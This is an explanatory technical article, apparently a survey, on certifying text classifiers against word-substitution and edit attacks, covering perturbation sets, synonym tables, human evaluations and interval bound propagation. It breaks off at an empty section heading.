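# Certified robustness of text classifiers to word substitutions and token edits

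## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier guarantees

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up a word embedding for each token, which is a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Words with similar uses tend to have vectors that are close together. Layers of arithmetic turn the sequence of vectors into one score per label, and the program returns the label with the highest score.

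Such classifiers do well on ordinary text, but it is surprisingly easy to make them err. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. The paper's network correctly labelled "it's the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides" as positive. When "provides" was replaced with "gives", the label became negative, although the change would not alter a reader's opinion of the film. A word-substitution attack is an automated search for such replacements. The attacker tries words of similar meaning, checks how each one changes the output, and keeps those that push the model towards a mistake.

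In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) tried such a search on a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model that many text classifiers of the time relied on. The classifier labelled 91% of unaltered film reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues. TextFooler uses a fairly simple method. It finds the words that matter most to the prediction and greedily swaps them for synonyms until the label changes (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*).

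Newer, larger models than BERT have the same weakness. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, as it classified SST sentences. Its accuracy fell from 90.56% to 72.69%. BERT's fell much further, but the attacker here could change at most five words and saw only the model's written answers, including its stated confidence, so the two results don't settle whether larger models are more robust.

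### The perturbation set and the certificate

An attack can prove that a model is fragile on a particular text, but its failure is very little evidence of robustness, because a better attack might be found later. Ruling out all attacks requires first defining the perturbation set, which contains every text an attacker is allowed to turn a given input into.

For word swaps the usual definition comes from Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Take an input $x$ with words $x_1, \dots, x_L$. For each position $i$ there is a set $S(x,i)$ of permitted words, which includes the original word. The perturbation set contains every text that results from picking one permitted word at each position:

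$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

The permitted words come from a synonym table, which lists the allowed replacements for each word. Some definitions also set a budget for the number of words changed. Ye and colleagues let the attacker change at most $R$ words, so the altered text lies within Hamming distance $R$ of the original (the Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ). They mainly study the harder case where $R = L$, the length of the text, which removes the budget. If the attacker may also insert and delete words, the changes are measured by edit distance instead.

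A certificate is a proof, for one input, that the classifier's label is the same on the whole perturbation set:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x)$$

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still uses essentially this condition, but also requires the label to be correct.

A certificate applies only to one text, one model and one set of edits. If the synonym table doesn't list "gives" as a substitute for "provides", the certificate doesn't cover that swap. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If a model classifies a sarcastic review and all its allowed variants as praise, that wrong label can still be certified. The standard score, certified accuracy, is therefore the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

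### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The quantity everybody would like to know is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model is correct for every text in the perturbation set. In most cases nobody can compute it. Two other numbers enclose it:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy because every correctly classified input with a valid proof is robust, but the proof method may miss other robust inputs. Accuracy under attack is accuracy on the altered inputs that one particular attack finds. It is an upper bound because an input is not robust if the attack succeeds on it, but an input that survives might still be misclassified under alterations that another search would find.

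Jia and colleagues computed an upper and a lower bound on the robust accuracy of three versions of a convolutional network (CNN), which passes a sliding window over the text, using 1,000 film reviews from the IMDB dataset. The upper bound came from an attack with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a population of 60 altered reviews over 40 rounds. The lower bound came from certificates computed with interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound for every activation through the network.

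| How the network learned | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Data augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Training against the IBP bound | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point in the last row, but in the middle row it could be almost anything up to 35.2%. The table doesn't show whether the attack was too weak or the bounds were too loose.

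The right-hand number is also easier to inflate, because it depends on the strength of the attack. Formento and colleagues ran four attacks on the same Llama model and the same SST task, and measured accuracies of 88.35%, 82.93%, 81.93% and 72.69%. A developer who had run only the weakest attack would have reported that word swaps barely affect the model. More recently, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, reduced a classifier from 76.8% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test inputs) to 5.8% with their own genetic attack, while an older attack called BAE reduced it to 27.6%. However, the new attack changed almost twice as many words and put no constraint on the meaning of the replacements, so part of the gap probably reflects a larger perturbation set rather than a better search.

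The inequality between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack holds only if both are measured for the same classifier, test texts and perturbation set. Papers do not always meet this condition. If the certificate covers one synonym table and the attack uses another, the two numbers are not lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy.

### Why nobody can check every variant

The obvious way to get a certificate is to run the classifier on every text in the perturbation set and check that its prediction never changes. This works for short texts and small perturbation budgets. Huang and colleagues did it for typos, where each character could change into that of one neighbouring key. Their largest SST case had 206 variants with up to one typo, 21,116 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three. They abandoned enumeration beyond three typos.

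Without a budget, the number of possible texts is the product of the number of options at each word, so it grows much faster. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes per word, which gives at most nine options at each position, including the original word. A text with 33 words that each have nine options has $9^{33}$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, variants. The median IMDB review in their experiment had $10^{31}$ possible variants, and the maximum was $10^{271}$. Classifying every variant of the median review at a billion per second would take about 300 trillion years.

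So most defences use only a sample of the possible alterations. Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of each text to the training data. Jia and colleagues added four copies per review, which raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 35.2%, as the table above shows. But four random draws out of $10^{31}$ can't support a claim about the rest.

Adversarial training chooses better examples by attacking the current model at each training step and training on whatever the attack finds. But the model learns to withstand that particular attack, which has to be fast because it runs so often, and testing with the same attack can overstate the model's robustness. Huang and colleagues trained a character-level SST model against HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose which symbol to change. With up to three typos allowed, the model scored 74.9% when tested with HotFlip,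 but only 25.8% when they checked every variant. About two thirds of the sentences that had withstood HotFlip had a misclassified variant that HotFlip never tried.

Adversarial training can still work. For synonym swaps on the same dataset, where the perturbation sets were far smaller (at most 5,136 texts for three swaps), the same comparison gave 76.8% and 74.6%, a tolerable gap of 2.2 points. But Huang and colleagues know the gap is small only because they could check every perturbed text. Nobody can do this for a full-length review with no limit on the number of swaps, so the model's owner can't tell whether the gap is large or small. In 2026, Bouri and colleagues still list the missing guarantee as a drawback of adversarial training.

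### Sound certifiers and the inputs they miss

A certifier has to reach a conclusion about all $10^{31}$ texts without checking each one. Methods that analyse the network itself generally do this by enclosing the perturbation set in a larger region with a simpler shape and bounding the model's scores over that region. If the label holds everywhere in the larger region, it holds for every text in the perturbation set.

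The drawback is that the region also contains points that correspond to no text. Suppose the score for "positive" beats the score for "negative" by at least 0.4 on every variant of a review, so the review is robust. A certifier that computes a guaranteed minimum lead of 0.1 will certify it. A cruder certifier might compute a minimum of −0.5, because its region includes a combination of values that no text can produce and for which "negative" wins. That bound is also correct, but it is too loose to certify the review.

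*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines two properties of verification methods, soundness and completeness, by the errors they rule out. A sound method never misses a violation, so it never certifies a fragile input. A complete method never raises a false alarm, so it certifies every robust input. A method must be sound to issue certificates, but it need not be complete. Complete methods, such as enumeration, require a lot of computation. *SoK* (2020), a survey of methods mostly for images, found that complete or very tight deterministic verification of general networks reached only models sized for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Practical certifiers for text therefore give up completeness.

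A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of fragility. The CNN with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 0.1%, while 7.9% of its predictions survived the attack. We can't tell from these figures whether the predictions that survived without a certificate are robust.

Soundness is also a property of a mathematical argument, and the code that implements the argument may lack it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) documents soundness faults in both the design and the implementation of earlier certifiers for global robustness, a related property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents networks that behave well in theory but output a different class when deployed in a hostile computing environment. "Must never certify a fragile input" is therefore best read as a requirement on the method, which a given program may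 or may not meet.

### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

Certificates from interval bound propagation are deterministic. The bounds follow from the weights by arithmetic, and chance plays no part.

Smoothing methods, the other large family, build a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that a base classifier gives most often on randomly altered copies of the input. They need only the base classifier's outputs, so they suit large models; *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models. The proof depends on the exact vote shares over all possible random copies, which are impractical to compute for the same reason as before. In practice, one draws a finite number of copies, counts the votes and applies a statistical test. Ye and colleagues use "not certifiable" as the null hypothesis and certify an input only if the test rejects it at a stated significance level,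 such as 1%.

The 1% is an upper limit on the chance that the random draw of copies produces a certificate for an input whose true vote shares do not support one. It is not the share of attacks that succeed. Unless such an error occurs, the guarantee covers every text in the perturbation set, however hard an attacker searches. Errors can add up over a large test set, though. If none of 1,000 inputs qualified for a certificate, a test at the 1% level could still certify ten of them on average. Drawing more copies allows a stricter level but requires more runs of the model.

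### The order of work

Someone who needs certificates has to choose the edits to cover first, because a method built for synonym swaps offers no protection against a deleted word. They then have to choose the certification method before training the model. In the CNN results, the same architecture had a certified accuracy of 0.1% after ordinary training and 74.2% after training against the bound that the certifier would later compute, so trying to certify a model that was trained without the method in mind may well yield no certificates. After training, they run the certifier on test texts that the model has not seen. The last step is to check the result by attacking the certified inputs with exactly the edits that the certificate covers. A single successful attack on a deterministic certificate means that there is a mistake in the proof or the code, while for a probabilistic certificate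 an unlucky random sample is another possible cause.

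## Deciding which edits to certify against

Choosing a perturbation set means judging which edits an attacker might make and which of those preserve the correct label. Later steps can't correct a bad choice. A set can be too large as well as too small. If it includes edits that change the correct label, a classifier must misclassify the edited text to be certified. For example, if the set allows "awful" to replace "superb", a classifier can be certified only if its prediction stays the same after the swap, even when the swap turns a positive review into a negative one.

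### Counting the variants of one sentence

For the review "a thin plot with superb acting", a synonym table might offer eight substitutes for each of "thin", "plot", "superb" and "acting" and none for the other two words. An attacker who may swap any number of words can produce $9^4 = 6{,}561$ texts, including the original, because each of those four words has nine options. An attacker limited to two swaps can produce $1 + 4 \cdot 8 + 6 \cdot 8^2 = 417$.

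Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, do without a table. They let the attacker replace up to $d$ words with anything at all, so the perturbation set contains every text within Hamming distance $d$. For a text of $L$ words and a vocabulary of $V$ words, its size is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{L}{j}(V-1)^j$$

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) sets $V$ to 50,265 for such counts, the vocabulary size of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. With that vocabulary, changing two words of the six-word review gives about 38 billion variants.

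Insertions and deletions should be measured by edit distance. If the attacker turns the review into "a plot with truly superb acting", the edit distance is 2, for one deletion ("thin") and one insertion ("truly"). The Hamming distance is 3, because the words between the two edits have shifted position. Character changes are counted by letter instead of by word. The review has 25 letters, and each could become any of 25 others.

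| What the attacker may do | Up to one edit | Up to two edits | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap words for listed synonyms | 33 | 417 | 6,561 |
| Change letters | 626 | 188,126 | $2.4 \times 10^{35}$ |
| Replace words with any word | 301,585 | $3.8 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Insert, delete or replace any word | 653,440 | $2.0 \times 10^{11}$ | infinite |

Only a synonym table can be used without a limit on the number of edits, because it restricts which words can replace each original word. Without that restriction, an attacker allowed to replace every word could turn a six-word text into any other, and only a classifier that gives every six-word text the same label could be certified.

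Some of these sets contain others. A text with two synonym swaps also has two replaced words, which puts it within edit distance 2 of the original. A certificate for edit distance 2 therefore covers the two smaller sets as well. But a certificate for synonym swaps at every position and a certificate for any two replaced words don't imply each other, because only the first covers four simultaneous swaps and only the second covers changing "superb" to "awful". Huang and colleagues (2024) compare certificates for different kinds of edits by the number of texts each covers, which they call certified cardinality.

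Inserting a single word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions. This is a practical problem, since published attacks such as CLARE and BAE-I insert words. A defender who knows that the attacker can't make certain edits may leave those edits out of the certificate. CERT-ED provides certificates for attackers who can only insert, only delete, only substitute, or do any combination of these.

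### What counts as one edit

All of these counts depend on how a "word" is defined. Huang and colleagues (2024) separate the tokenizer that defines the attacker's edits from the tokenizer inside the model. In their experiments, an edit changes one whitespace-separated piece of text, while RoBERTa splits the same text into word fragments.

The misspelling "fo0tba1l" for "football", an example from Zeng and colleagues, is two character edits but only one word edit. The model's own tokenizer may well break it into several fragments, so one word edit can change several of the model's tokens. Writing "foot ball" takes only one character insertion but two word edits, a substitution and an insertion. A certificate for Hamming distance doesn't cover this change because it makes the text longer.

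A certified radius of 3 means little without its unit. A radius of three space-separated words is a stronger guarantee than one of three characters, because it covers any number of misspellings inside those words. The CERT-ED method also lets the defender choose characters as the unit, but then an attacker reaches the certified limit with a few typos.

### How to build a synonym table

Standard word embeddings are a poor source of synonyms because opposites such as "good" and "bad" are used in similar ways and so have similar vectors. Most synonym tables therefore start from counter-fitted vectors, which are embeddings adjusted to pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart.

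Jia and colleagues take the eight nearest neighbours of each word in a counter-fitted space, provided they lie within a maximum distance. They adapted this list from an earlier genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. The neighbours of a word are the same in every sentence, so Jia and colleagues add a filter at test time. A language model, which assigns probabilities to texts, scores a window of six words on either side of the swap. A substitute $w$ stays in the set only if

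$$\log P(\text{window with } w) \;\ge\; \log P(\text{original window}) - 5$$

With natural logarithms, a swap may make the passage up to about 150 times less probable, which is fairly lenient. Training uses the unfiltered list so that the classifier doesn't specialise in swaps that pass one particular language model's filter.

They also use the original text to fix the permitted words in advance. Alzantot's attack applied swaps one at a time and looked up new neighbours after each, so it could replace a word repeatedly and end up far from its original meaning. One swap could also change which others were allowed, which makes the set of reachable texts hard to define. Fixing the permitted words in advance makes the choices at different positions independent, as the definition of $B(x)$ requires.

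The drawback is that the filter checks each swap with the rest of the original text unchanged, so it doesn't check combinations of swaps. In one altered review that Jia and colleagues print, the attack produced "I figured it was unthinkable how the am it".

Ye and colleagues use a similarity threshold instead of a fixed number of neighbours. They count two words as synonyms if their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) is at least 0.8 in a similarly adjusted space. This definition ignores the surrounding sentence. It is symmetric, as their set-up requires, so if "film" is a synonym of "movie", "movie" is also a synonym of "film". Lists of nearest neighbours need not be symmetric, since a word in a crowded part of the space may have eight neighbours closer to it than a word that lists it. Their smoothing method draws random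 words from separate, larger sampling sets.

A substitution table can also distort training. The attacker can't change words that are missing from the table, so training for certified accuracy strongly pushes the model to rely on those words. Jia and colleagues noticed this and deleted every word outside the 50,000-word counter-fitted vocabulary before the text reached the classifier. Otherwise the model could have scored well simply because the table was incomplete.

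### Why merging synonyms fails

With a synonym table, a much simpler defence seems possible. If synonyms share a symbol, the classifier can't distinguish "film" from "movie". Swapping synonyms then wouldn't change its input, so every text would have a certificate without any calculation.

Merging linked words into one symbol fails because similarity in these tables isn't transitive. If "film" is linked to "movie" and "movie" to "picture", all three must share a symbol, and so must everything linked to "picture". Jia and colleagues followed the links in their table and found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words fell into a single class, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that can't tell those words apart is useless. Of the remaining words, 24,389 had no neighbours, so merging would have had no effect on them.

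Smaller clusters reduce this problem but still discard distinctions between words. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) criticise the Synonym Encoding Method for this. The method is a defence that gives all the synonyms in a cluster the same embedding, and they accept that it works well against attacks.

### Whether the swaps are really synonyms

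Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the candidate lists against WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by sense. They looked up the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours for words that TextFooler had changed in news items. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms of the word as used in the sentence. Another 1.01 were synonyms of the word in some other sense, 1.55 were different forms of the same word, and 27.22 were none of these.

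WordNet is a strict standard, and a word it doesn't list may still be a tolerable substitute. The first eight neighbours are probably also better substitutes than the next 22. Even so, these figures make it hard to describe the usual tables as lists of synonyms.

Taking candidates from WordNet doesn't solve the problem, because most words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a reasonable substitute for "recommend", but "urge" belongs to a different sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that draws on WordNet, and found that 20.2% matched the word's sense in the sentence while 75.4% did not. They used a program to classify the senses, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

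### What human readers think

Human judgment is a better test, but early evaluations were small. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, used 100 sentences per task and two judges.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran a larger study with crowd workers. For each combination of attack and dataset, they sampled 100 successful attacks and collected ten ratings of each. The workers saw the original and altered texts together and rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot's genetic attack averaged 2.70.

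Morris and colleagues then looked for settings that would pass. Workers agreed that a swap preserved meaning only when the cosine similarity of the two words was about 0.9, whereas TextFooler accepts 0.5. With that threshold, a similar one for whole sentences and a grammar check, the average ratings rose to about 4. The attack's success rate against BERT on IMDB reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. When they removed only the word-similarity threshold, the rate rose to 87.1%. So the contents of the synonym table account for most of the apparent fragility. By this standard, Ye and colleagues' 0.8 threshold is too loose, though their vector space differs slightly.

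Hauser and colleagues judged four attacks more harshly. They showed workers 100 swaps from each attack, each in a short passage, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether they agreed that the swap preserved meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and the other attacks did worse. An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every swap is. If 24% of swaps are valid and the swaps are independent, an attack with three swaps is valid about 1.4% of the time. Applying this reasoning to the actual numbers of swaps, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. Independence is a rough assumption, although they argue that it makes the estimate understate the share of invalid attacks. They also object to the 0.9 threshold because it rejects many swaps that judges had accepted at lower similarity.

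A certificate concerns the label, and a text can lose some of its meaning while keeping its label. "Handsome movie" is an odd replacement for "beautiful movie", but both are praise. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured both kinds of loss by asking 378 people about more than 3,000 film and service reviews, some original and some altered by nine attacks. Participants gave the original texts the correct label 88.78% of the time and the altered ones 71.86%.

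The results for individual attacks varied widely around the average. The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler and 84.2% for a faster version of the genetic attack, which Dyrmishi and colleagues credit to Jia and colleagues' paper. Neither differs significantly from the figure for the original texts. BAE and CLARE, which get their candidate words from a language model, both scored 55.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. A language model proposes words that fit the sentence, and these can reverse its meaning, as when "awful" replaces "superb".

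This is fairly encouraging evidence for using tables built from counter-fitted vectors, at least for sentiment. But the texts had at most 50 words, and the genetic attack changed no more than a fifth of the words in each. The perturbation set of Jia and colleagues lets every listed word change at once, and the study gives little evidence about texts changed that much.

Whether an edit is safe also depends on the task. In *AdvExpander* (2020), three workers labelled each of TextFooler's altered question pairs from QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Their accuracy was only 71.5%. A typical harmful edit replaced "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised engineer", which would hardly affect the sentiment of a review but changes the meaning of a question.

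*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports more favourable results. Three judges per text correctly labelled 94% of altered IMDB reviews and 91% of altered examples from MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The swaps came from the same WordNet candidates as PWWS, for which Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 74.8%. A few strange words may obscure the meaning of a long review less than that of a short one, but that wouldn't explain the MNLI result, because MNLI texts are short. The disagreement is unresolved, and anyone who builds a table for a new task should have people label a sample of the altered texts before training.

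### The attacker's table is unknown

Zeng and colleagues reject synonym tables for another reason. They consider it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows which substitutes the attacker will use, as a certificate for synonym swaps does. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates per word, while the table of Jia and colleagues has eight. BERT-Attack generates candidates with a language model during the attack, so the defender has no fixed table to certify against. Other attackers misspell words. A certificate for arbitrary changes to any $d$ words covers all of these substitutions.

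The defender can still use any table that contains the attacker's, since a certificate for a set of substitutions also covers every subset. Ye and colleagues suggest a crude extension for words outside the list, adding a placeholder for unknown words to every synonym set. But larger tables are harder to certify against, and judging by Chiang and Lee's counts, most of the additional entries would be poor synonyms.

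A more serious reply is that an edit can change the true label. Huang and colleagues (2024) concede that a few edits can change what a text means, and that sentiment may depend on a single adjective. Suppose the correct label of "a thin plot with superb acting" is positive, and that it becomes negative when "superb" becomes "awful". A classifier that labels the original review correctly and has a certificate there for one arbitrary word change must then mislabel the altered text.

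Zeng and colleagues don't count an altered text as an adversarial example if human annotators would give it a different label or couldn't decide. But their certificate depends only on how many words are changed, so it covers those texts too. It therefore makes most sense where many words point to the same label. They can certify more than half of the items in AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, against any five changed words, but more than half of the sentences in SST against only two. That may be because a sports story usually contains many sports words, although differences in length probably contribute.

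A limit of two or five words also leaves out attacks that make many small changes. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the genetic attack changed 15 words of a film review. A five-word certificate would not cover this attack, but a synonym certificate would if all the swaps were in its table.

Certificates based on a synonym table and certificates for a budget of arbitrary edits can't replace each other. For short texts whose label depends on one or two words, a carefully checked synonym table is the better choice, although it gives no guarantee against edits outside the table. For long texts with plenty of redundant evidence, robustness to a budget of arbitrary edits is a realistic requirement for a good classifier.

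### Tasks with real attackers

Much of the research uses film reviews and news topics, where few people have a reason to attack. Huang and colleagues (2024) make this point and add datasets for spam and unreliable news, whose texts average between 228 and 385 words. They name content moderation as another task where adversarial text is a particular concern. The longer texts suit certificates for arbitrary edits. Insertions are useful to spammers, who can add harmless words without changing the sales pitch. In one example from the CERT-ED paper, the CLARE attack defeated an undefended spam filter by inserting two words.

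These attackers are also constrained because, as Dyrmishi and colleagues observe, malicious text usually has to work on people after it passes the filter. Hate speech fails if no reader finds it hateful, and a phishing email fails if its strange English makes readers suspicious. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. How much this limits a sensible attacker depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues give the example of illegally shared documents, whose readers know that someone has altered the text and don't mind as long as they can understand it.

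Attackers also tend to want one kind of mistake. A spammer wants the filter to let spam through and has little reason to make it block legitimate mail, so certified accuracy on spam matters more than the average over all messages.

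## Bounding every layer with intervals

Interval bound propagation bounds the classifier's scores over the defender's chosen perturbation set without listing the texts in it. It uses elementary arithmetic to compute an interval for every number in the network, from the embeddings to the label scores. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) worked out how to train image classifiers this way in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Jia and colleagues (2019) and Huang and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to text.

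### A box around each word's substitutes

Intervals suit images because an attacker can make each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Words are discrete. "Good" can become "great", but there is no text halfway between them. Jia and colleagues bridge this gap at the embeddings. For each position $i$ and each coordinate $j$ of the word vector, they take the smallest and largest values among the permitted words:

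$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

Here $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector for word $w$. The intervals for one position form the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of all the substitutes.

Suppose a review consists of the single word "good", and the synonym table also permits "great" and "fine". Their two-coordinate embeddings are (1.0, 0.2) for "good", (1.2, 0.4) for "great" and (0.6, 0.1) for "fine". The classifier multiplies the coordinates by the weights (1, −2), adds the results and labels the review positive if the sum is above 0. "Good" scores $1.0 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, and the other two words each score 0.4. All three scores lie in [0.4, 0.6], so the label is robust.

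The box runs from 0.6 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. Its lowest score is $0.6 - 2 \times 0.4 = -0.2$, and its highest is $1.2 - 2 \times 0.1 = 1.0$. The computed interval, [−0.2, 1.0], is six times as wide as the true range and includes the decision threshold at 0, so there is no certificate. The lowest score occurs at the corner (0.6, 0.4), which combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "great", but no word lies at that point.

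A longer text has one box per position. If the attacker may change every word, as in Jia and colleagues' setting, treating the positions separately loses nothing, because the attacker can also choose each word separately. But boxes can't express a budget such as "at most three swaps". *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that IBP accepts only intervals as input. Any position might be among those changed, so every position needs its full box, and the boxes together then allow all the words to change at once.

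### The rule for each kind of layer

An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of fixed weights $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$. Convolutions and averages are special cases. Gowal and colleagues describe the input intervals by their centres $\mu$ and their radii $r$ (half their widths), and compute

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The output interval is $[\mu' - r',\ \mu' + r']$. In the example the centre is (0.9, 0.25) and the radius is (0.3, 0.15). The new centre is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and the new radius is $0.3 + 2 \times 0.15 = 0.6$, which again gives [−0.2, 1.0]. This takes two matrix multiplications, so bounding a whole network costs about as much as running it twice. The rule is still in use. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) restates it in much the same form and runs its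 experiments with CTRAIN, an open-source library for certified training.

Most activation functions, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0), the sigmoid and tanh, never decrease as their input increases. Applying such a function to both ends of the input interval therefore gives the output interval. For example, ReLU turns [−0.2, 1.0] into [0, 1.0].

These two rules cover simple feedforward and convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues derived additional rules for text models that also multiply activations together. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, multiplies values by gates that control how much of each value passes on. The extreme values of a product occur at the ends of the two intervals, so the rule computes all four products of endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. A gate in [0.2, 0.9] and a value in [−1, 2] give the products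 −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the result lies in [−0.9, 1.8]. For a dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, the rule adds up the bounds on the separate products.

Attention layers, which weight some words more heavily than others, also use the softmax function. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The weight of word $c$ is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

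$$u'_c = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives the lower limit. Jia and colleagues do this calculation with logarithms to avoid numerical errors, because a rounding error could in principle make a bound invalid.

Each rule gives the tightest possible interval for a single output if its inputs can vary independently within their intervals. The inputs usually depend on each other, but IBP doesn't track how. For example, if two words both have attention scores in [0, 1], each attention weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. If the layer uses these weights to average two values that are both 1, the result is always 1 because the weights sum to 1. IBP adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, which gives an interval from about 0.54 to 1.46.

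The errors grow with depth. In an affine layer, each output radius is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so contributions that would cancel for any real text don't cancel in the bound. If the absolute weights for each output sum to 2 and the input radii are equal, the radii double at each layer, and ten such layers widen the intervals about a thousandfold. This is the main reason plain IBP fails on deep transformers such as BERT.

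### From score intervals to a certificate

At the last layer, IBP gives an interval for each label's score, or logit. It then takes the worst case these intervals allow, with the label being tested at its lower bound and every other label at its upper bound. If the tested label still has the highest score, no text in the perturbation set can change the prediction. For certified accuracy, the tested label is the correct one.

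This last comparison can also lose information. Suppose the final layer computes the score for "positive" as $h$ and the score for "negative" as $h - 0.1$, and $h$ lies in [0.4, 0.6]. "Positive" always leads by 0.1. But the separate intervals are [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5], and the worst combination has "positive" behind by 0.1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction with the final affine layer before they compute any bounds. Then $h$ cancels, the lead becomes $h - (h - 0.1) = 0.1$, and the proof succeeds. This adds little computation because it only combines two sets of weights.

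### Evaluating the corners at the first layer

Huang and colleagues reduce the looseness at the input instead. They observe that an affine function over a set of points and the space between them reaches its minimum and maximum at the points themselves. One can therefore run each permitted text through the first layer and record the smallest and largest result for every unit, without drawing a box around the embeddings. In the example, this means computing the scores of "good", "great" and "fine", which gives the exact interval, [0.4, 0.6], and certifies the review.

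For a text with several words, they list the original and all $M$ texts that differ from it by one permitted substitution. They call the convex hull of these texts, which is the set of all their weighted averages, a simplex. When the attacker may make one substitution, evaluating the simplex's $M + 1$ corners gives exact intervals for the first layer. The method uses the ordinary interval rules from the second layer onwards.

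For up to $\delta$ substitutions, the number of possible texts quickly becomes too large. Huang and colleagues keep the same $M + 1$ corners and move each one $\delta$ times as far from the original. If $x_0$ is the vector representation of the original text and $p_m$ that of the text with substitution $m$, the new corner is

$$x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0)$$

The stretched region contains every text with up to $\delta$ substitutions at different positions. Suppose $\delta = 2$, and one substitution shifts the representation by $d_1$ and another by $d_2$. The text with both substitutions is at $x_0 + d_1 + d_2$, halfway between the stretched corners $x_0 + 2d_1$ and $x_0 + 2d_2$.

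Stretching makes the bound loose when some words matter much more than others. If one swap lowers a score by 0.2 and the only other swap lowers it by 0.05, the two together can lower it by at most 0.25. The stretched simplex allows for a drop of 0.4, because it counts the more damaging swap twice. But it still accounts for the limit on the number of swaps. Suppose the most damaging swap for each word of a 20-word sentence lowers the score by 0.2. For an attacker with three swaps, the simplex allows for a drop of 0.6, whereas a box around all the positions would have to allow for at least 4.

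The two regions suit different perturbation sets. The simplex is useful for a few substitutions in a short text. It would be a poor choice for a review in which 200 words can change, because its corners would lie 200 times as far from the original input as any real substitution.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

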